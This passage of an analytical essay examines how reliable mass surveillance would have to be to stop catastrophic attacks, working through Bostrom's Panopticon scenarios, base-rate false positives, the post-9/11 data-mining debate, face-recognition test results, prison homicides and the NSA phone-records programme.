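| 99.9999% | 0.008 | 99.2% |

In bio-doom, where one success is enough, a society that accepts a total risk of 1 per cent could miss only about one attempt in 800,000. The "virtually perfect reliability" that Bostrom requires would mean an *r* of about 99.9999 per cent in this case. His moderately easy version requires teams of five, so 8,000 people could form at most 1,600 teams. The society could then miss one attempt in 160,000, still a far stricter standard than people usually mean by "reliable".

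Prevention can fail more often with easy nukes because each successful attack destroys one city. If society can bear the loss of 100 cities, an *r* of 98.75 per cent, or one miss in every 80 attempts, keeps the expected loss to that number. The chance of losing more than 100 is still close to one half, but raising *r* to 99 per cent reduces it to about 1 per cent. If each city had three million people, losing 100 would mean 300 million deaths, so "bear" here means only that civilization carries on. At an *r* of 95 per cent, the expected loss would be 400 cities, which would reach Bostrom's threshold for civilizational devastation.

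With the same 8,000 attackers, the tolerable miss rate is about 10,000 times lower for bio-doom than for easy nukes. Doubling the number of attackers halves the tolerable rate for either weapon. In a 2022 post, Schneier blames "the six-sigma guy", somebody six standard deviations from the average. In a normal distribution, about one person in a billion is that far out in one direction, which would be only eight people worldwide. Keeping the total risk from eight attempts to 1 per cent would require missing no more than one attempt in 800.

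The earlier calculation about halving the number of attackers can be repeated with *r* for a society that did not know which weapon it faced. A system that stopped 99 per cent of attempts would reduce the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by about half, because the 80 attempts that still succeeded would be enough to cause a catastrophe with many of the possible weapons.

These requirements apply to the whole world, including places with no surveillance. Suppose a system stopped every attempt by the people it watched, but watched only 99 per cent of humanity. The other 80 million people would include 80 members of the apocalyptic residual, all of whom would succeed if nobody else stopped them. To keep the total risk from bio-doom at 1 per cent, even a flawless system could leave no more than about 10,000 people unwatched. This is why a single uncooperative state matters so much in Bostrom's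 biological case. He compares such a state, even one that is well governed in every other respect, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists.

### Chains and layers

A surveillance system is less reliable than its individual parts if all of them have to work to stop an attempt. In the High-tech Panopticon, a tag has to record the dangerous act, the software has to flag it, an officer has to recognize it, and the police have to arrive in time. If each step works 99.9 per cent of the time, the system stops about 99.6 per cent of attempts, and about 32 of the 8,000 succeed. For the system to miss only one attempt in 800,000, each step could fail no more than once in about 3.2 million.

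People rarely perform at that level, even when lives depend on it. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) draws on several hospital studies to estimate that staff get the dose wrong 1 to 2 per cent of the times they give a drug. Watching a video feed is a different job, so the comparison is only a rough guide. But if officers missed 1 per cent of the real attacks they were shown, that step alone would let through about 80 attempts. Telling officers to treat more people as suspects might help, but it would also cause more false alarms.

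Adding layers of prevention has the opposite effect, because an attempt has to get past all of them. A society might restrict a scarce ingredient, watch people for signs of preparation, and guard likely targets. If each layer independently missed 1 per cent of attempts, all three would miss only one in a million, and the 8,000 attempts would lead to an average of 0.008 successes. This would meet the strict bio-doom requirement even though each layer was only 99 per cent reliable. Layering is therefore the most promising way to achieve very high reliability, provided the layers are independent.

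This condition is demanding because the second layer would have to stop 99 per cent of the attempts that had already defeated the first, and these would tend to come from the more careful and capable plotters. If the first layer misses 1 per cent of attempts, but the second and third each miss 10 per cent of what reaches them, the average number of successes rises from 0.008 to 0.8, and the chance of at least one success rises from under 1 per cent to about 55 per cent. All three layers might still look 99 per cent reliable if each were tested separately against ordinary attempts.

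Extra safeguards can also create new ways to fail. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that more guards might produce less security through three mechanisms. A single fault or disloyal person can defeat several safeguards together (common-mode error), guards can leave the work to one another (shirking), and people can take greater risks because they feel better protected (overcompensation). Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, used these hypotheses to simulate a simplified security system with a growing number of guards. The results supported two of the three, including common-mode error. The simulation shows that the mechanisms could reduce security, but not how often they outweigh the benefit of more guards in practice.

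A worldwide Panopticon would give disloyal insiders plenty of opportunities. At the earlier estimate of one officer for every 200 people, it would employ 40 million officers. If they resembled the general population, about 40 of them would belong to the apocalyptic residual. Background checks might remove some and monitoring might catch others, but any who remained could help an attack get past several safeguards at once.

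### A hidden flaw

The most serious threat to a system of many good layers is a weakness that all of them share. Suppose a surveillance system is perfect except for a 10 per cent chance that it has a hidden flaw, such as a kind of preparation that nobody taught it to recognize, which would make it miss 1 per cent of attempts. If the flaw exists, about 80 of the 8,000 attempts succeed, and in the bio-doom case civilization has practically no chance of surviving. The overall chance of survival is therefore about 90 per cent, and better cameras or faster police cannot raise it unless they also remove the flaw. To bring the total risk down to 1 per cent, the designers would have to be at least 99 per cent sure that there was no such flaw.

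The same flaw would matter less for easy nukes, because losing 80 cities is within the assumed limit of 100. If the flaw missed 5 per cent of attempts, 400 cities would be lost.

Ord and colleagues studied the general problem of trusting a calculation that gives a very small risk. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the event that the argument behind the calculation is sound (a different *A* from the number of attempts). Then:

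P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*)

A safety report gives only P(*X* | *A*), the probability of a catastrophe *X* if the report's argument *A* is right. For example, a report might put this risk at one in a billion when there is a one-in-1,000 chance that its argument is flawed and, if it is flawed, a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

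The calculated risk for three independent layers was 0.8 per cent. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the layers share a flaw that makes catastrophe nearly certain, the formula gives a risk of about 10.7 per cent.

The 10 per cent is only an illustration, but serious errors are not rare. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Another study they cite found errors in about 11 per cent of a sample of statistical results in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, though most came from rounding or transcription. A closer parallel to a hidden flaw in surveillance software is an error in a standard Java search routine, which went unnoticed for nine years because it appeared only in searches of very large lists.

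They divide such errors into mistakes of theory, of modelling and of calculation. The designers of a surveillance system could make all three, by misunderstanding how someone could use the weapon, overestimating how well officers work, or getting a sum wrong. Careful arithmetic protects only against the last. Before the American Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, as Bostrom recounts, scientists calculated a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. The bomb produced 15. The scientists had assumed that one form of lithium in it would not contribute to the reaction, and their range did not allow for that assumption being wrong.

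Testing would not prove that a system was reliable enough either. To be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than one attempt in 800,000, its operators would have to run about 2.4 million realistic trials without a miss. About 240 would be enough to show, with the same confidence, that it misses fewer than one in 80. Even millions of trials would reveal little about kinds of attack the testers had not imagined.

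A second, independent argument for safety can reduce this doubt because, as Ord and colleagues note, it makes it less likely that every argument is flawed. The people checking a surveillance system should therefore use different methods and data from its designers, and work out for themselves what an attack might look like. If they started from the designers' list of warning signs, they would probably miss the same attacks.

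### Variation between attackers and uncertainty about all of them

So far we have assumed that every attempt has the same chance of getting through. But some attackers are much more capable than others, and nobody knows how good the system is overall. Differences between attackers and uncertainty about the system change the expected chance of survival in opposite directions, so they need to be treated separately.

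Suppose that the 8,000 attempts produce one success on average and that a single success ends civilization. If every attempt has a one-in-8,000 chance, civilization has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving. If instead one attacker is certain to succeed and the other 7,999 have no chance, the average is still one success, but civilization is certain to end. For a given average, variation in attackers' chances of success lowers the chance of survival.

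If all attackers have the same chance of success, uncertainty about that chance makes civilization more likely to survive for the same average number of successes. Suppose the system is equally likely to be perfect or to miss one attempt in 4,000. The average is again one successful attack. Civilization is certain to survive if the system is perfect and has about a 14 per cent chance if it is not, so its overall chance of survival is about 57 per cent.

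The difference comes from whether successes tend to occur together. When one success is fatal, a second does no further harm. Under shared uncertainty, all the expected successes fall in the bad case, where several may happen and all but one are redundant. With one certain attacker there is always exactly one success, so the average includes no redundant ones.

If the attackers' individual chances *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on have the average *P*, the product of all the (1 − *p*ᵢ) is at most (1 − *P*)^*E*, because the geometric mean of these factors never exceeds their ordinary mean. If *P* is shared but uncertain, the relevant quantity is the average of (1 − *P*)^(*Ey*) over the possible values of *P*. By Jensen's inequality, this is at least as large as the formula's value at the average *P*, because the curve bends upwards.

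Differences between attackers barely affect the overall risk when each has only a tiny chance of success, but they matter when a few are very likely to succeed. Uncertainty about a probability that all attackers share can matter enormously over long periods. In Sotos's model with 10,000 capable people, a *P* of one in ten million gives civilization less than a one-in-20,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years. If *P* is instead equally likely to be zero or one in five million, its average is the same, but civilization's chance of lasting that long is about 50 per cent.

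The hidden flaw is another example of shared uncertainty. A 10 per cent chance that the system misses 1 per cent of attempts means that it misses one in 1,000 on average. Civilization would have about a 90 per cent chance of surviving 8,000 attempts, which is the chance that the flaw is absent. If the misses were independent at the same average rate, the chance of survival would be 0.03 per cent. Not knowing whether the flaw exists doesn't make anyone safer. Finding out would change the forecast, but only repairing the flaw would reduce the danger.

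### When attackers and defenders respond

In both Sotos's formula and the example of 8,000 attempts, people act independently of one another. But one successful attack could easily lead to more. Bostrom expects that after the first nuclear attack of this kind, people everywhere would be keenly aware that it was possible. Attempts might then come in waves, and a police force that could stop one plot at a time might fail to stop twenty on the same day.

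The long-run risk also depends on whether the annual risk changes. If the 8,000 attempts were spread over 50 years and new plotters kept replacing the old ones, a system that missed one in 800,000 would face a 1 per cent risk every half-century, or about 18 per cent over 1,000 years. Any constant risk makes the end of civilization almost certain eventually, which is the logic behind Schneier's "sooner or later". But if the risk began at 0.1 per cent a year and halved every decade, the total risk would be only about 2 per cent, however long civilization lasted. Steady improvement can therefore keep the total risk low even if the system never becomes perfect.

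Deterrence works by reducing the number of attempts. The apocalyptic residual by definition does not fear punishment, but some of its members might give up a plan they expected to fail, since failure would not bring the destruction they want. If half of them gave up, the watchers could miss twice the share of the remaining attempts without increasing the risk. The gain might be smaller, though, because the people who went ahead would probably include those best able to avoid detection.

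Defenders can also learn if they survive. Suppose a system stops 90 per cent of the first 80 easy-nukes attempts, and society loses eight cities. If society then improves the system to 99.9 per cent, it loses about eight more cities in the remaining 7,920 attempts. Without the improvement, it would lose around 800 in total. In bio-doom, society can learn only from failed attempts. There might be many of these, because a system that misses one in 1,000 would stop 999 attempts on average before its first failure. But attackers could learn from them too, and the first failure might come much earlier than the average.

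Better defences could help more than better surveillance. In Sotos's model, a vaccine or protective equipment that cut the number of people able to end civilization from 10,000 to 100 would lengthen civilization's median lifespan from 700 to 70,000 years, just as stopping 99 per cent of attempts would. A defence that limited the damage from an otherwise fatal attack to something comparable to the loss of a city would do more. In the 8,000-attempt example, it would raise the tolerable miss rate from one in 800,000 to one in 80. Schneier on Security calls resilience, the ability of systems to survive unexpected and devastating attacks, the best answer available. It notes that the United States survived Hurricane Katrina's devastation of New Orleans, but warns that resilience may protect us only for a while, because the technology of attack will keep improving.

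## False alarms and missed threats in screening

A useful screening system has to distinguish plotters from harmless people, since simply flagging everyone would also catch every plotter. Harmless people outnumber plotters so heavily that a system can be right about almost everybody and still accuse hundreds of innocent people for every plotter it finds.

### One correct flag in a thousand

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged person really is a plotter. Let *b* be the base rate, *f* the false positive rate, and *s* the sensitivity, which is the share of plotters whom the system flags. Then:

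P(plotter | flag) = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

The numerator is the share of the population that the system flags correctly, and the denominator is the share that it flags at all.

Suppose, for illustration, that 8,000 of the world's eight billion people are plotters, and that a screening system flags 99 per cent of plotters and 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 7,920 plotters and miss 80. It would also flag about 8 million innocent people, so only about one flag in a thousand would be correct.

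A flag from this system is strong evidence, since a plotter is 990 times as likely as an innocent person to receive one. But the odds that any given person was a plotter started at about one to a million, and multiplying them by 990 brings them only to about one to a thousand. With the same sensitivity, the false positive rate changes the result as follows:

| False positive rate | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people per plotter flagged |
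|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 million | about 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 8 million | about 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 800,000 | about 100 |
| 0.001% | 80,000 | about 10 |
| 0.0001% | 8,000 | about 1 |

Catching all 8,000 plotters instead of 7,920 would barely change the last column. The false positive rate affects it far more, but lowering that rate usually means missing more plotters. Most detectors give each person or event a score, and their operators choose the threshold score that triggers an alarm. Raising the threshold flags fewer innocent people but misses plotters who look fairly ordinary.

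### A hundred innocent prisoners for every plotter

Bostrom remarks that a frightened public might accept a hundred innocent prisoners for every real plotter. That ratio corresponds to a false positive rate of about 0.01 per cent. Worldwide, governments would imprison nearly 800,000 innocent people, and the 80 undetected plotters would still be free. Governments could find room for these prisoners, since the world's prisons now hold roughly 11 million people, but it would be harder to cut the false positive rate to a tenth of the rate in the worked case.

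Bostrom also imagines governments imprisoning people in advance whenever "some set of unreliable indicators" gives them more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city. This is nearly the same standard, because a 1 per cent chance means 99 innocent people for each plotter. But if one person in a million is a plotter, someone at that threshold is about 10,000 times as likely to be one as the average person. Indicators that could identify such people would be extremely informative, even though 99 per cent of those people would be innocent. Truly unreliable indicators would leave almost everyone far below 1 per cent, so the policy would imprison few people, whether plotters or not.

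In a note, he suggests a milder policy: barring people under only weak suspicion from the equipment and materials they would need. A mistake would then harm an innocent person much less than imprisonment would, so society could tolerate more mistakes. This might work for a weapon that requires specialized laboratory equipment, but nobody could keep 8 million people away from glass and batteries.

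### Watching everyone every day

In the worked case, each person is screened once, but the High-tech Panopticon would screen everyone continuously, so its designers would have to count false alarms per unit of time. If it raised one false alarm per million person-days, the average person would be falsely flagged about once every 2,700 years. Across eight billion people, it would still raise 8,000 false alarms a day, or about 2.9 million a year.

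Eight thousand alarms a day is manageable. If each took an officer ten minutes to review, fewer than 200 officers working eight-hour shifts could review them all. Sending two officers out for four hours after every alarm would occupy about 8,000 more. The total is a tiny fraction of the millions of officers in the earlier staffing estimate.

Getting the rate that low is difficult. If the software assessed each ten-second clip of video separately, it would assess 8,640 clips per person per day. To raise only one false alarm per million person-days, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless clip in 8.6 billion. Even a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent per person per day would produce 8 million false alarms every day.

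Real plots would also be very rare among the alarms. If the 8,000 attempts in the earlier example were spread evenly over 50 years, there would be 160 a year, or one for about every 18,000 false alarms. An officer who reviewed 10,000 alarms a year would see a real plot about once every two years. He would have good statistical grounds for assuming that any given alarm was false, but if he always acted on that assumption, he would let the plotter through.

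Some people would also set off more alarms than others. If all the alarms came from a million people whose work happened to look suspicious, each would set off about three a year. Officers would learn to recognize these people and probably stop taking their alarms seriously, which would make any plotter among them easier to miss.

### The dispute over data mining

American researchers argued about these problems after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when officials were considering searching large collections of personal records for signs of terrorist planning. *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (Jonas and Harper, 2006) opposed searching for patterns in this way. Jeff Jonas was a data scientist at IBM, and Jim Harper worked at the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization.

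Their first objection was that there were too few past attacks to learn from. Companies that look for credit card fraud build their models from many thousands of known cases a year. Major terrorist attacks happened only once or twice every few years, and each was planned differently. Without a known pattern, investigators might look for anything unusual, but then plotters could escape notice by acting normally.

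Their second objection was that terrorists are so rare that even an accurate system would flag mostly innocent people. They cited the law professor Jeffrey Rosen's calculation that a system with 99 per cent accuracy, searching the American population of nearly 300 million for the 19 hijackers, would identify some 3 million people as potential terrorists. Investigating them all would take agents away from genuine leads. In testimony to the Senate the next month, Harper (2007) added that the searches would expose Americans to investigation for lawful behaviour.

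Jonas and Harper also described an actual search. Shortly after the attacks, Hank Asher, who owned the data company Seisint, searched its records for people with characteristics, including ethnicity and religion, that he thought might suggest links to terrorism. He eventually listed the 1,200 people he considered most threatening, including five of the hijackers.

Jonas and Harper say this list had a false positive rate of more than 99 per cent, meaning that more than 99 per cent of the people on it were not hijackers. The calculations above use the term for the share of innocent people who are flagged, and by that measure the rate was only about 0.0004 per cent. The list contained 239 other people for each hijacker, which is within a factor of three of the hundred-to-one ratio. A random list of 1,200 Americans would almost certainly have contained no hijackers.

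The search did remarkably well by that measure, but Asher made the list after the attack, when people knew who had carried it out and how. He could choose characteristics that fitted those men, which someone searching a month earlier could not have done. Even with hindsight, his list left out 14 of the 19 hijackers. In bio-doom, a search that missed 14 of 19 plotters would be almost useless on its own.

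Jonas and Harper preferred to start from known suspects and follow their connections. The government already suspected two of the September 11 hijackers and knew that they had entered the country. One was listed in the San Diego telephone directory, and the hijackers shared addresses, telephone numbers and a credit card. Following these links avoids much of the base-rate problem, because a plotter's close associate is far more likely to be involved than a stranger. But the method works only if investigators already have a suspect and that suspect has associates they can find.

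A committee of the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, reached a similar but more qualified conclusion in *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008). The report judged that searching for unusual patterns was not a technically feasible way to identify terrorists automatically. Most unusual patterns have harmless explanations, and the false leads would use up any reasonable number of investigators. The executive summary warned that even well-managed programmes were likely to produce significant rates of false positives.

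The committee was more favourable to searching for patterns that analysts had reason to connect with an attack. Such searches might expose plots similar to earlier ones and could force terrorists to replace tested methods with untested ones. But the committee wanted a human to examine every result, and opposed arresting or searching anyone solely because of what a computer had found.

### Staged checks

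Kim Taipale, founder of a research centre on technology and security policy, replied directly to Jonas and Harper. In *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*, Taipale (2007) accepted the base-rate arithmetic. In his own example, a system that is 99.9 per cent accurate searches 300 million people for 3,000 terrorists. It flags 2,997 of them along with 299,997 innocent people, which is Bostrom's ratio of a hundred to one. But the example assumes one terrorist per 100,000 people, ten times the base rate in the worked case.

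He objected that any sensibly designed system would work in stages, rather than search one database once and treat everyone it flagged as a terrorist. It might start with all frequent-flyer accounts, pick out those that several people share, and then keep only the ones with some connection to a suspected terrorist. Investigators would look closely only at the people who were left.

The arithmetic strongly supports him if the stages' errors are independent. Suppose everyone flagged in the worked case faces a second check with the same error rates. That check leaves about 8,000 of the 8 million innocent people flagged, along with 7,841 plotters, so about half of the remaining flags are correct. A third such check leaves about eight innocent people flagged.

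Each check also misses 1 per cent of the plotters who reach it, so the system misses 80 plotters after one check, 159 after two and 238 after three. In the earlier easy-nukes example, society could bear the loss of 100 cities. A second check would protect millions of innocent people but push the losses beyond that limit. Extra checks in a series help the plotter, unlike extra layers of prevention, because fooling any one of them clears him.

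Taipale recommended a first stage that tolerates false alarms so that it misses few plotters, followed by a second stage that uses a more accurate and expensive method. Suppose the first stage catches 99.99 per cent of plotters and flags 5 per cent of innocent people, and the second catches 99.9 per cent of the plotters sent to it and flags 0.01 per cent of the innocent people. Together they would miss about nine of the 8,000 plotters and leave 40,000 innocent people under suspicion, or five for each plotter found. This would be an excellent result, but it would require a second check on 400 million people, using a method one-tenth as likely to accuse an innocent person as the system in the worked case.

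He also proposed finding missed plotters through their links to those the system had already identified. He reported modeling research in which a staged system of this kind produced far fewer false positives and virtually no false negatives. He acknowledged that researchers still had to find out whether real systems could do this at an acceptable cost.

His argument depends on links between people. He observed that attacks large enough to endanger a country generally still required some organization, so analysts could search for the network. In the easy-nukes case an attacker would need no organization, and catching one lone attacker would give no lead to the next. His method suits moderately easy bio-doom much better, because the members of a team would leave links to follow.

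Because there are few past attacks to learn from, Taipale suggested looking for the smaller acts that come before one, such as identity theft, money transfers, weapons purchases and surveillance of a target. These are common enough for software to learn to recognize, and a combination of several might reveal a plot. He also thought analysts could learn from exercises in which experts plan an attack using what they know of terrorists' methods. These approaches are reasonable for familiar kinds of terrorism but work less well for a newly discovered weapon, whose warning signs nobody would yet know.

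The two sides disagreed less than their language suggests. Taipale agreed that a match should only prompt further inquiry and never count as proof of guilt. He also quoted an earlier blog post in which Jonas wrote that data mining could be "quite useful" for deciding which of many suspects to investigate first. The two sides still disagreed about whether software could find a useful first group of suspects when investigators had no name to start from.

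### When a distinctive act gives the plotter away

Much of the case against data mining concerns attempts to predict what people intend. The best reply from the Panopticon's defenders is probably that it could be used to watch for what people do instead. The National Research Council made a related distinction between intent and capability. Investigators infer intent from evidence such as a person's friends, reading and membership of organizations. They assess capability from training or purchases of suspect items. The committee considered assessing capability less subjective and less threatening to privacy.

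In 2008, the National Research Council found that links between bodily or behavioural signs and mental states were strongest for simple states such as basic emotions, weak for deception, and non-existent for terrorist intent. It considered monitoring these signs suitable at most for selecting people for further checks, and its members did not agree that any of the techniques was ready for use against terrorism. Newer instruments may be able to measure more, but they would still need some bodily sign that plotters show and other anxious or angry people do not.

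An act can be much better evidence than a state of mind. Jonas and Harper cite the American case *Terry v. Ohio*, in which an experienced police officer saw men repeatedly walk past a shop window and look in. He questioned them, patted them down and found weapons, and the Supreme Court approved the search. Jonas and Harper say the men's behaviour fitted a pattern of planning a robbery but no common pattern of lawful behaviour.

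The second half of that test limits how accurate any detector can be. Suppose every plotter performs a certain act, and a fraction *q* of innocent people also perform it for lawful reasons. A camera that recognizes the act perfectly will flag all of those innocent people, so the false positive rate cannot fall below *q* unless the system uses other information. If a million people in the world lawfully carried out the same laboratory procedure, perfect recognition would flag 125 innocent people for each of the 8,000 plotters. To reach Bostrom's ratio, no more than 800,000 people could lawfully carry it out.

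Watching for acts therefore works best when almost nobody has an innocent reason to perform them. The National Research Council gives the example of a checkpoint scanner that reports only whether someone is carrying a weapon, without showing an image of the person's body. A gun under a coat at an airport is a good target for such a system because few passengers have a lawful reason to carry one there. Glass, metal and a battery on a kitchen table are a very bad target because people have many innocent reasons to keep them at home.

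Second checks also help less when innocent people do the same things as plotters. Suppose that this is true of 100,000 of the 8 million innocent people flagged in the worked case, because of their lawful work. A second camera watching the same actions will flag them again. About one in 15 of the remaining flags will be correct, compared with about one in two when the mistakes were independent, and a third camera will make almost no difference. Only a different kind of information can clear these people, such as a licence, a record of what they ordered, or a conversation with their employer.

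A government could make an ambiguous act more distinctive by requiring a licence for it. Anyone who did it without one would then be suspicious, whatever their reason. Some plotters might hold licences, but at the assumed base rate a million licence holders would include only about one plotter. A check with a 0.1 per cent false positive rate would flag about 1,000 innocent people among them. That is still about 1,000 false alarms per plotter, but investigators could interview 1,000 people carefully, which they could not do for 8 million.

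Acts usually become more distinctive as an attack approaches, but the police have less time to stop it. They can infer almost nothing from a knife purchase, and although a stabbing leaves no doubt, it comes too late to prevent the injury. A useful warning sign has to appear late enough that most innocent people's behaviour no longer resembles the plot, and early enough for the police to act.

### What face recognition tests have measured

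Face recognition is one of the most extensively tested detection technologies. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs tests in which software searches for one face among millions of stored ones. Testers count how often the software fails to find someone who is in the collection, and how often it returns a match for someone who is not.

*NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (ID Tech Wire, 2024) reports that NEC's software missed 0.15 per cent of the people it should have found, at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent. The worked case has the same false positive rate but lower sensitivity. *FRVT 1:N Identification*, an undated page from the vendor Neurotechnology, reports that the best software missed 0.12 per cent in a search of 12 million police photographs, at a false positive rate of 0.3 per cent.

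These rates are impressive and still improving. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), another company that sells such software, announced that it had come first in the 12-million-person test. It also claimed to have cut its errors in matching visa photographs to border photographs by more than 40 per cent since its 2025 entry. In slides with results up to 2026, NIST's Grother shows lasting gains across the industry and warns that users may keep using old software.

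A miss rate of 0.12 to 0.15 per cent means one miss in roughly 700 to 800 searches. If such misses were the only possible failure, this rate would easily meet the earlier easy-nukes requirement of no more than one miss in 80. It would fall short of the bio-doom requirement of no more than one miss in 800,000 by a factor of about a thousand.

Neurotechnology's results for its own software also show how misses trade off against false alarms. When the software had to determine without human help whether it had found a match, it missed 0.65 per cent of the people in the 12-million-person collection at a false positive rate of 0.3 per cent. When it always returned its best candidate, the right person failed to come first in only 0.13 per cent of searches, a fifth of the earlier miss rate. But the software then also returns a candidate for every innocent person, and a human has to reject it. NIST's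 *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) found that for at least 5 per cent of images, the scores of true and false matches were too similar to separate and a person had to decide. Newer software has probably reduced that share.

NIST also tests whether software can tell if two photographs show the same person. In March 2026, Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reported that software from Iris ID ranked 112th of more than 350 entries on border photographs. With the threshold set to allow one false match per million comparisons, it failed to match two pictures of the same person 1.08 per cent of the time. Even a fairly ordinary product can therefore have a very low false match rate.

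A false-match rate of one in a million comparisons can't be read as a rate per person, because a search may compare each person with many faces. Suppose that a government knew the faces of all 8,000 plotters and compared everyone on Earth with each of them once. An innocent person would have about a 0.8 per cent chance of matching at least one plotter, so the search would flag some 64 million innocent people. It would also miss about 86 plotters. Better software would make fewer errors of both kinds.

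The more serious limitation is that these tests begin with a photograph of the person to be found. They measure how well software can find somebody on a list, which would help police locate a known suspect who had disappeared. To find an unknown plotter, the Panopticon's software would have to interpret actions, and high accuracy with faces is no evidence that it could.

### Why plotters are harder to catch than test subjects

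Most of the face recognition results above come from police, visa and border photographs, in which people generally face the camera and keep still. Grother's slides list a separate NIST test for face searches in video of people who are not cooperating. A plotter who knows about the cameras has a reason to behave differently from a traveller, so an error rate measured on travellers is probably too low for him.

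Average accuracy on examples chosen by testers is also a poor guide to interception when attackers can find out where the system is weakest. Suppose a test contains 100 equally common kinds of preparation, and a system always recognizes 99 of them but never the other one. It scores 99 per cent. If half the attackers learn which kind it misses and use it, the system will catch only about half of all attempts. If all of them do, it will catch none.

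Taipale replied that forcing plotters to take precautions also creates opportunities to catch them. In operations against the IRA, the British often placed a roadblock at a major junction and watched the smaller roads nearby for drivers trying to avoid it. Precautions also take time, and people make mistakes when they change their habits. This is a good argument when innocent people rarely try to avoid checks. But many drivers turn off to escape a queue, and a plotter who behaves normally does nothing that watchers could recognize as avoidance.

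The September 11 hijackers mostly used their own names and did little to conceal their activities, so testing a screening system on people who weren't hiding might have given a fair estimate of its chance of finding them. But if a system catches careless plotters easily, most of the plotters it misses will be careful ones.

Nobody could easily measure how often a screening system missed real plotters. Almost everyone in the population is innocent, so operators can estimate the false positive rate by investigating alarms and counting the mistakes. To estimate the miss rate, they would need to know who the real plotters were, including those who raised no alarm. Companies looking for fraud usually learn eventually which transactions were fraudulent, but the National Research Council noted that investigators rarely have such knowledge about terrorists.

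Researchers can instead insert invented plotters into a large set of records, or use the records of past attackers, and see whether the software finds them. The National Research Council considered success with past attacks necessary for any system but not sufficient, because past attacks cannot represent unprecedented ones. It also said that invented data cannot provide real-world validation. An attack with a new and easily built weapon would be unprecedented, so the measured sensitivity would be least reliable for the weapon's first users.

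## Crime and terrorism under heavy surveillance

Nobody can measure in advance how often a screening system would miss real plotters. But prisons, police states, streets full of cameras and one country's telephone records give some idea of how much close surveillance misses.

Surveillance can reduce crime by deterring people who expect to be caught, letting the police step in before an act is complete, and helping them identify the culprit afterwards. Deterrence does little against the apocalyptic residual, and identifying the culprit comes too late if he has already destroyed a city, so only stopping attempts in time raises *r*.

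Crime can therefore fall sharply even when *r* is low. Suppose that 1,000 people in a town would commit a certain crime if nobody were watching. Cameras deter 400 of them, and the police stop 60 of the 600 who go ahead. Crime has fallen by 46 per cent, but someone who cannot be deterred still has a 90 per cent chance of success.

### Prisons

Prisons come closest to total surveillance. Guards count the prisoners, search them, read their mail and decide what they may own. Even so, *Mortality in State and Federal Prisons, 2001–2019* (Carson, 2021) reports 143 homicides in American state prisons in 2019, or 12 per 100,000 prisoners. The count includes deaths from force used by staff and from assaults before the victim went to prison, so other prisoners may have killed fewer than 143.

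These figures show that close control does not eliminate killing, but they do not give a value for *r*, because nobody knows how many attempts the guards stopped. If they stopped nine in ten, there were about 1,430 attempts that year, and if they stopped 99 in 100, about 14,300.

Four states, New Hampshire, North Dakota, Vermont and Wyoming, had no prison homicides between 2001 and 2019. Their prison systems are small, so this is weaker evidence of perfect prevention than it seems. North Dakota recorded only 21 prison deaths from any cause in those 19 years, and Vermont 74. Nationally, homicide caused about 2 per cent of state prison deaths. At that rate, the expected number of homicides is less than one in North Dakota and one or two in Vermont.

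Drugs also get into prisons. Deaths from drugs or alcohol in state prisons rose from 35 in 2001 to 253 in 2019. These deaths are an indirect sign of contraband, since a very small quantity can kill and prisoners can make alcohol themselves. State prisoners died this way about half as often as other adults of similar age, sex and race, which suggests that prison makes drugs harder to get.

State prison homicides nearly quadrupled from 39 in 2001, even though the number of male prisoners fell slightly. Understaffing may explain part of the rise, since many American prisons have struggled to fill posts, and an officer responsible for a large unit cannot see into every cell or reach every fight quickly. Gangs and drug debts may also have contributed, and Carson's figures cannot separate these causes.

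A defender of the High-tech Panopticon could reasonably say that such prisons are badly watched, and that a camera on every prisoner would do better. But guards have powers that police outside lack, such as locking everyone in and searching anyone at any time. Killing with an improvised weapon takes seconds and needs only ordinary objects, so it is a fair parallel to easy nukes. Bio-doom is different, because a team would find it very hard to run a laboratory in a cell for a year.

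### The telephone records of a whole country

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US National Security Agency (NSA) began collecting records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk. By 2013 it was receiving nearly all call records from certain companies and keeping them for five years. The records listed the numbers involved and the date and length of each call, but not what anyone said. An analyst could start a search only from a number that one of 22 officials had found reasonable grounds to link to terrorism. The analyst could then see that number's contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those people in turn.

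Jonas and Harper preferred this method to data mining. Its use on almost everyone's records shows how much investigators gain when they can see the whole network.

US intelligence agencies gained very little from the telephone records programme. They gave the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent watchdog within the US government, a list of 54 counterterrorism successes, and the board reported in January 2014 that 12 of these involved the records. In five of the 12, the records had only helped to show that a foreign plot had no American connection. In most of the others, the records repeated what the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had learned by other means.

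The board had access to classified material and found no case in which the programme had helped discover an unknown plot or stop an attack. In seven years it had arguably identified one unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver named Basaaly Moalin, who was sending money to the Somali group al-Shabaab. The FBI had already investigated him once and closed the case. New America's *Do NSA's Bulk Surveillance Programs Stop Terrorists?* put the sum at $8,500 and found that the FBI waited two months after the NSA's tip before tapping his telephone, even though having everyone's records ready to search was supposed to save time.

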